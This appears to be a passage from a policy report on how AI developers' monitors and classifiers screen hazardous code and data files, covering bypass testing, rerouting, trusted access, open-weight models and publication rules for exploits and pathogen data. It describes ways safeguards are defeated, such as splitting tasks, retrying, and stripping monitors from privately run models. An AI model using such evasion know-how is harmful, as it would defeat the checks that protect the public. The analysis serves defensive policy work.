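OpenAI lists prompts, tool calls and outputs among what its monitor covers, but reports recall and precision only for prompts and responses. A retrieved file arrives in a tool result, while the tool call contains little more than an instruction, such as a search query or a command to open a named file. "Outputs" might include tool results, but the fuller description of the monitor mentions only prompts and what the model generates. The published figures therefore do not show how well the monitor classifies a fetched script or spreadsheet, or even whether it reads one directly.

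Suppose humidity correction is the dangerous subject, and a user asks an agent to correct the weather station's humidity readings. The prompt names the subject, so the topical classifier passes it on. The agent then opens a spreadsheet with the columns `id`, `t`, `rh` and `d`. The command contains only a file name and the result only a grid of numbers, so a monitor reading either one alone would find nothing suspicious. The model then writes that sensor 4 reads three points too high. A monitor can catch this sentence because it states in words what column `d` means.

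If the agent instead writes the corrected readings to a new file and reports only that it has finished, its response is as uninformative as the spreadsheet. The monitor then has to rely on the request and the code the agent ran.

Developers do test how models handle tool results, but the danger they test for is prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes two such tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than its predecessor on attacks through email connections and slightly worse on attacks through function calls. Both tests came from the same data as the training examples, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles new attacks. They also do not measure whether a model or monitor recognises a working exploit in a tool result. GPT-5.4 Thinking was also OpenAI's first general-purpose model with mitigations for High cyber capability, which OpenAI based on those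 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's Codex agents run without network access by default, both in OpenAI's cloud and on the user's own computer, but users can allow access to chosen sites or the whole internet. OpenAI set this default because of concerns about prompt injection, leaked credentials and software licences. It also keeps out hazardous files from the web, although agents can still read files already in the user's project.

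### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes another two-stage design. The two are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners.

The first stage for cybersecurity is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The system combines the results of both stages to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as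 an agent, because those would make widespread abuse possible.

Probes may handle code and tables better than small text classifiers do. A small classifier can interpret `rh_offset_calib` only from what it learned in its own training, while a probe uses the activations of a model that already reads code well. Because the model computes activations for everything in its context, a probe could in principle respond to a retrieved file as soon as the model reads it. Anthropic reports no test of this in its account of the cyber safeguards.

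The closest thing to such a test is ExploitBench, in which a model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build an exploit. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, and Anthropic's figures include 410 attempts. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

This is excellent recall on material that was mostly code. But every attempt was explicitly aimed at building an exploit, so there were no ambiguous cases and no harmless ones to flag by mistake. The average of 27 turns also suggests that the safeguards usually responded to what the model was doing rather than to the patch, which it would have had from the beginning. The model had presumably made some progress by then, but the card does not show how much.

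Tests show that the safeguards are hard but not impossible to defeat. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could split a task into pieces, retry and start again, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed a few hours to get answers to single cyber questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of malicious agent work done, but it could not reliably get long tasks completed.

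### The safety margin and how Anthropic has moved it

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many requests that it believed were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin has the same effect as a low threshold for blocking, and it usually limits someone who gets slightly past the classifier to the low-risk material next to the boundary. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

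The boundary has moved several times since.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with nearly all biology queries blocked | More false alarms than at any earlier launch |
| 30 June | A retrained cyber classifier is announced | Blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but flags more routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | A rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks |
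| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with new cyber safeguards | 60% fewer cyber false positives |

The June retraining followed a dispute with the US government. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It classed the episode as a minor breach of the safety margin but still retrained the classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

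Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms. They affect ordinary programming, which suggests that the requests the classifier had to learn to stop look much like debugging. The regression test discussed earlier raises the same problem in a single file, since its input both confirms a repair and demonstrates a flaw.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company described harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts for comments, then generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results and symptoms or help a student with biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so professional researchers cannot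 use the model for much of their work.

Users clearly gain from an 85% fall in fallbacks, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy. It would be the same whether the classifier still caught every dangerous request or had started to miss some. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no recall figure.

The September figure has a similar ambiguity. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes part of the 60% reduction to a policy change: users may now use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Some requests that used to count as correct blocks are now permitted. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also describes a wider safety margin, because the new model is more capable. The margin could widen while false alarms fell only because Anthropic also changed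 what it wants to block.

The new boundary partly follows the type of file. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, as Claude Opus 5 already did. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 does not allow this for compiled programs, and its classifiers also block penetration testing and exploit generation. This is presumably because people with a program's source code are often its maintainers, while an attacker may have only the compiled version. That holds for a company's private software, but anyone can download the source code of an open-source project.

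### What happens to a file after rerouting

When a classifier flags a request, the user usually still gets an answer. Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and, for biology, Opus 5 by August. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, with GPT-5.2 as the weaker model. Because a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, developers can set a lower threshold than they could if the system withheld a file.

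Rerouting protects well against what a strong model can do with code. In one test, Anthropic gave models a collection of crashes that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser and asked for a working exploit. Most of these crashes would be level 1 PoCs in the terms used earlier. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 8.8%. Both models started with the same files, so nearly all of the difference came from the models. Rerouting an exploit request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of what Fable 5 would have added to those files.

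Rerouting to a weaker model protects much less against a table whose numbers are hazardous. Any model that can read a spreadsheet can repeat a value from it or explain a column heading, and the weaker model presumably receives the same conversation. If the calibration table were dangerous, Opus 4.8 could state the correction for sensor 4 as well as Fable 5 could. Protection would then depend on the weaker model's own filters. Anthropic runs classifiers against harmful chemical and biological use on all its recent frontier models, so a rerouted biology question is still screened, though presumably by a narrower check than the one that rerouted it.

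### Judging the whole exchange

Evidence from these monitors mostly supports checking everything in a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues had already found that one classifier reading the input and output together was harder to defeat than two reading them separately. Testers at 10a Labs, a security company, spent about 20 hours trying without success to get a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards to create ransomware. They told Anthropic that the classifiers responded to more than risky keywords and recognised the overall pattern of an operation "once enough pieces appeared together".

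A model can connect related requests itself, without a separate monitor. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers had supplied. A system that checked each message alone would have had much less reason to refuse.

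OpenAI extends the principle beyond one conversation. It concluded from its threat modelling that the most serious cyber risk is best assessed by looking at whole operations rather than separate actions, so it adds up risk signals for each account over time. Companies that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Judging each file alone would miss somebody who fetches forty old exploits, all for one hospital's equipment, because fetching any one of them is not unusual.

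Long observation also requires the developer to keep records, which many companies do not want. Anthropic plans a system for business customers that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention.

The method is limited for data files because the monitor may have little time to detect a pattern. An exploit takes many steps, and Fable 5's safeguards had 27 turns on average before they flagged an attempt. A question that a table can answer may take one turn, so if the monitor needs several pieces of evidence, the user may have the number before it detects a pattern.

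Some hazards also fall outside every monitor's scope. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover scams or cryptocurrency wallet theft. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it does not consider others harmful. The trading script that Chen and colleagues describe, which sent a user's wallet key to a scam site, would be outside the cyber classifiers' scope even if they analyzed it perfectly.

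### Trusted access

Sometimes even the whole conversation does not show whether the user is a penetration tester or a criminal. To deal with this, developers with trusted-access schemes check who a user is and then relax some safeguards for that user.

Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, individuals verify their identity and companies can apply for whole teams. A separate invitation-only programme offers more capable or more permissive models. OpenAI supports uses including penetration testing and work on evading detection. Participants are still monitored and can lose access if they frequently ask for harmful actions. Besides its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic offers a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. For Fable 5.1, it developed a biology access programme with the US government.

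A hospital's security team could then open an exploit that the same monitor would withhold from an anonymous user. The schemes also reduce the harm from false alarms, since the people most affected by them can get access.

But OpenAI lists several ways verification can fail, including a malicious user passing the checks, the company that verifies identities making a mistake, and a banned user returning under another name. Even when verification correctly shows that a person works in security, it doesn't show that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test.

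### What the monitors cost defenders

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected. The affected sessions are not spread evenly. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic classes incident response and log analysis as benign uses, so by its standards these were false alarms.

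Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Some of those tasks concern security, so not every fallback was a mistake.

For another benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks, at least three times the rate for ordinary sessions. On graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which would have been a serious loss to a scientist. Anthropic's later updates have presumably reduced both effects.

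Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If security staff switch to a developer with weaker monitoring, the monitor will have hindered defenders and removed one source of information about attackers.

OpenAI has had a similar problem with accounts. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it applied many of its checks to the whole account instead of the single request, so a suspicious session could affect a developer's later, harmless work. Joining Trusted Access restored access to the model, but OpenAI accepted that this would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests in most cases. Checking requests is fairer to a developer who once opened a strange file, but it is worse than checking accounts at detecting a slow accumulation of such files.

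OpenAI warns that false alarms also create more cases to review and can delay finding a real attacker.

### Models that run without a monitor

These monitors work only when the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can run it on their own computer with any software and remove a monitor as easily as any other program. In that case, only the user sees the request, the file and the answer together. A company that hosts open-weight models for others can add a monitor, but it has no control over private copies.

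How much this weakens the case for monitors depends on how far behind the private models are. The gap has closed for the simplest tasks. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, was among the models that reproduced the Amazon researchers' demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The strongest models were still far ahead on hard exploitation in June. The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on Firefox shows this, although Anthropic did not include any open-weight model in that test. A monitor on the strongest models can therefore deny attackers a great deal of help for as long as weaker models cannot do the same work.

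Retrieved files narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models by supplying part of what the weaker ones lack. Both models that did better with working PoCs in Saebo and colleagues' experiment have public weights. For a data table, a stronger model may have little advantage to begin with. So the files for which a developer's monitor helps least are also the ones that a privately run model can use best.

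Circuit breaking can build some resistance into a model's weights, but anyone with a private copy can fine-tune the model and supply the hazardous document, the combination that defeated circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. For these users, only the search engine that finds a hazardous file and the site or journal that publishes it could still keep it out of the model's context.

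## Rules on publishing and obtaining exploit code and hazardous data

Code-sharing sites, journals and data repositories can keep a hazardous file out of a model's context by not publishing it or by controlling who downloads it. One public dispute over such a decision involved GitHub, and another involved two leading scientific journals. Both ended with rules or advice that favour publication.

### The Exchange exploit

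On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Days later, the security researcher Nguyen Jang combined two of the flaws in a proof-of-concept exploit and posted it on GitHub. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down within hours. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* reports that hackers had already broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States by then. The code did not work as posted, but three researchers said it worked after some adjustments. Jang accepted the removal and said he had wanted to warn people to patch their servers.

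Other researchers were angrier because Microsoft had already released a patch. Some accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner, by removing the exploit while leaving up exploits for other companies' products. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates*, some experts replied that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' software too. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021), a security company's blog post, sympathised with Microsoft because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched.

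In April 2021, GitHub asked for comments on draft rules for exploits and malware. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) distinguished "actively harmful content", which GitHub would ban, from "at-rest code" that supports security research, which it would welcome. The draft banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Most people who commented disliked it. Jason Lang of the security firm TrustedSec objected that GitHub was appointing itself to decide what causes harm, and that some people might count all of Metasploit, a standard toolkit for security testing, as harmful. Robert Graham of Errata Security pointed out that attackers' tools already downloaded his code automatically, so he would technically be breaking the new rule.

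GitHub published the final version of its policy on exploits and malware in June. According to *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub now explicitly permits dual-use security research and assumes that people who post it have good intentions. The policy bans using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss, and includes a right of appeal.

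### What GitHub allows now

GitHub's current rules keep this approach. They prohibit using the site to carry out an attack, but allow even a level 4 PoC if its purpose is research. GitHub restricts a dual-use file only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site to distribute it during an ongoing campaign. It then usually puts the file behind a login. It removes content only as a last resort, when a login requirement isn't possible, as with a gist, GitHub's format for sharing a single snippet. Jang's code was a gist, so the current rules might well have led to the same removal.

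GitHub makes its restrictions temporary where feasible and does not use them to remove other copies from the site. El Yadmani and colleagues found that it had taken down only five of the 92,602 repositories they studied for breaking its terms. The rules are stricter for npm, a GitHub-run registry from which programs install JavaScript components, because GitHub regards npm as a place for running code and not for research.

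A login requirement would also block anonymous downloads, whether by an attack script or by a hosted AI fetch tool without an account. A coding agent that uses its operator's GitHub account would presumably still get the file. The requirement would therefore block the tools with the least information about their users, which is a sensible result even though GitHub designed the measure for a different problem.

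### The bird flu papers

The dispute over data began ten years before the Exchange exploit dispute. In autumn 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review two unpublished papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*.

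In December, the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an article in which the board's members explained this unanimous recommendation, which they called unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the public needed to know about the threat, but that the details could help someone create a dangerous virus. In effect, the board accepted the second premise for these two papers, because it judged the conclusions safe to publish in prose but the methods and data unsafe.

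The advice was not binding. According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, one research team disagreed with the board but still sent *Science* a revised paper. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to leave out the details if the US government created a way to share them with researchers and health officials who needed them.

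Creating that system was the hard part. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened versions under tight security. They concluded that leaving out the details was not a viable option for these papers, for three reasons:

- There was no practical way to share the details with laboratories in many countries and still keep them confidential.
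- The methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing.
- Health officials urgently needed the findings to watch for dangerous changes in the virus.

US export controls were another obstacle. According to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, they apply to information withheld for security reasons and would have made it impossible to share the missing data.

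The board met again in March 2012 to review revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, the data could improve surveillance, and withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and existing surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon. Both sides agreed that scientists urgently needed a controlled way to share sensitive findings. In April, NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the US health secretary agreed with the board's new advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012).

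The reversal is weaker evidence for openness than it first appears, because the researchers had revised the papers and the board had received new unpublished data and security information. One member later said that the board would have preferred to keep its original advice, so it probably changed that advice partly because there was no way to share the details. The 12-to-6 vote also shows how much specialists can disagree about whether a document is dangerous, even when they have the full text and can question the researchers.

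### Five tiers for biological data

Recent proposals would create the access system that was missing in 2012. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, argue for controls on biological data, an idea endorsed by more than 100 researchers. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe in detail a set of tiers called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The level assigned to data depends on how much training on it would help an AI model learn dangerous abilities.

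| Tier | Data it covers, in outline | Who could get the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General sequence and structure data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Data on how certain animal viruses behave, such as which species they can infect | Users whose identity the provider has verified |
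| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect people spread and cause disease | Users with approval for a specific use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening in advance |

For the top two tiers, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already does this with health records. A language model's search tool could not fetch a BDL-3 table from such a system, because the table would have no public address.

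Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules on pathogen data. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would review each decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as government-funded ones, unlike many earlier US research rules. The deadlines and appeals are a response to the National Institutes of Health's experience with human genetic data, where access committees can take months and scientists find some decisions arbitrary.

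A repository adopting the tiers today would have to interpret them itself, because the Board would need an act of Congress and Bloomfield and colleagues call their example data types preliminary. US criteria for repositories that hold federally funded data would probably allow such restrictions, since they call for openness consistent with the "protection of sensitive data", according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

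The tiers are also a poor match for retrieval, because Bloomfield and colleagues designed them around training. The researchers suggest that the rules could depend partly on how much data an experiment produces. That makes sense for a model that learns general patterns from a large dataset, but a model that retrieves a file may need only one small table. A 40-row spreadsheet could fall below a size limit and still contain the value that someone needs.

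Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) also proposes managed access, but partly because US biological data are scattered across systems that do not work together. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from the biosecurity group NTI|bio to control access to biological AI tools instead of data.

The main practical worry is delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks whether the tiers would have held up research in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials recognise the outbreak, but it might not cover older data on related viruses, which researchers also need in the first weeks.

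### Journals and supplementary files

Journals are the last check before most research data become public. Journals and their peer reviewers recognised the problem with the H5N1 papers before publication, and the board's members praised them for it. But those papers were on an obviously sensitive subject. It is unclear whether journals check supplementary files for hazards as carefully as main texts, and it seems doubtful, because a reviewer who can read a ten-page article closely is unlikely to go through every row of a long supplementary table.

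Classifying data earlier would reduce this problem. In 2012, the board argued that scientists should identify dual-use risks early in a project instead of when a paper is ready to publish. If researchers had already assigned a tier to each dataset, a journal editor could ask for the tier and refuse to host anything above BDL-0 as an ordinary download, without needing to understand the columns.

### Openness, restriction and copies that remain

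Supporters of openness have good practical reasons for publishing this material. A security team with a working proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit can practise against a realistic attack. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, argued in CyberScoop that published exploits can push organisations to install patches. Scientists need methods and data from other laboratories to check their results. Students learn from the same material, and security researchers such as those at Google's Project Zero publish PoCs partly to teach others.

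In favour of restriction, some analysts answered Moussouris that small organisations lack the resources to patch at once, and criminals without exploits of their own also benefit from a published one. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary suggested a compromise in which researchers study the exploit privately and publish only advice on defending against it. This keeps much of the defensive value, but security teams could not use the advice to test their defences.

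The case for removing a published file is weaker if people have already copied it. Malwarebytes predicted that any exploit GitHub deleted would reappear elsewhere, because someone would already have saved it or would write another. Skilled people also didn't need Jang's code. The security company Praetorian worked back from Microsoft's patch to the original flaw and published an account of how it did so.

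However, the same fact strengthens the case for acting before publication, when only a few people have the file. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), high-risk biological data can't be recalled once they reach the open web. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose rules only for newly created data, not for data that are already public.

The effect of a restriction also depends on how long the hazard lasts. An exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch, so a delay of even a few days may protect some servers. GitHub's temporary restrictions therefore suit code reasonably well. No patch reduces the hazard from a table of measurements, so a short delay achieves little and hazardous data need lasting access controls.

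The Geneva participants argued that experts could work out the missing H5N1 details. This is a strong objection to withholding them if experts are the main concern, but a weaker one if beginners are, since beginners could not have worked them out in 2012. However, better AI models could help beginners reconstruct what a journal had left out.

### A label attached at the source

Publication rules could also help a retrieval filter by producing labels. If the lettuce workbook's subject were dangerous and its authors had assigned it to BDL-3, the repository could record that tier next to the file name, and a fetch tool could check it before downloading anything. The filter would not have to interpret `PPFD` or find the caption in another document. A label would also work for compiled programs, archives and long tables.

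GitHub already recommends something similar for code. It asks, but does not require, people who post potentially harmful research to describe it in a disclaimer in the README or code comments. A filter can easily read a disclaimer in ordinary prose. The disclaimer would be more useful if it also gave the PoC's level on a scale like Saebo and colleagues', and whoever wrote the PoC can usually judge that level.

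In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 files are hazardous, and a filter with a strict threshold catches 5 of them and flags 10 harmless ones. If accurate warning labels identify 4 of the hazardous files and the filter catches half of the other 6, together they catch 7, still with 10 false alarms. This gain depends on accurate labels, and authors may apply them inconsistently or leave them off. A filter can therefore use a warning label as evidence of danger but should not treat a missing one as evidence of safety.

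Attackers could also find the most dangerous files by searching for the warning labels. This is a serious objection to labeling files that anyone can download, but it matters much less if access to the files is controlled, because attackers could find them but not open them.

Labels are also easy to lose. Someone who copies a spreadsheet to another site may leave its tier behind, and a system that cuts a labelled file into chunks has to attach the label to each one. A filter can recognise exact copies by comparing their hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) with a list from the original source. This could cover many files, since most of El Yadmani and colleagues' repositories were exact copies, but an edited copy has a different hash. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding identifying marks in the data, but acknowledge that such marks are hard to preserve through editing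 and must not make the data less accurate. Most files that are already public would have no label, so a filter would still have to judge them by their contents.
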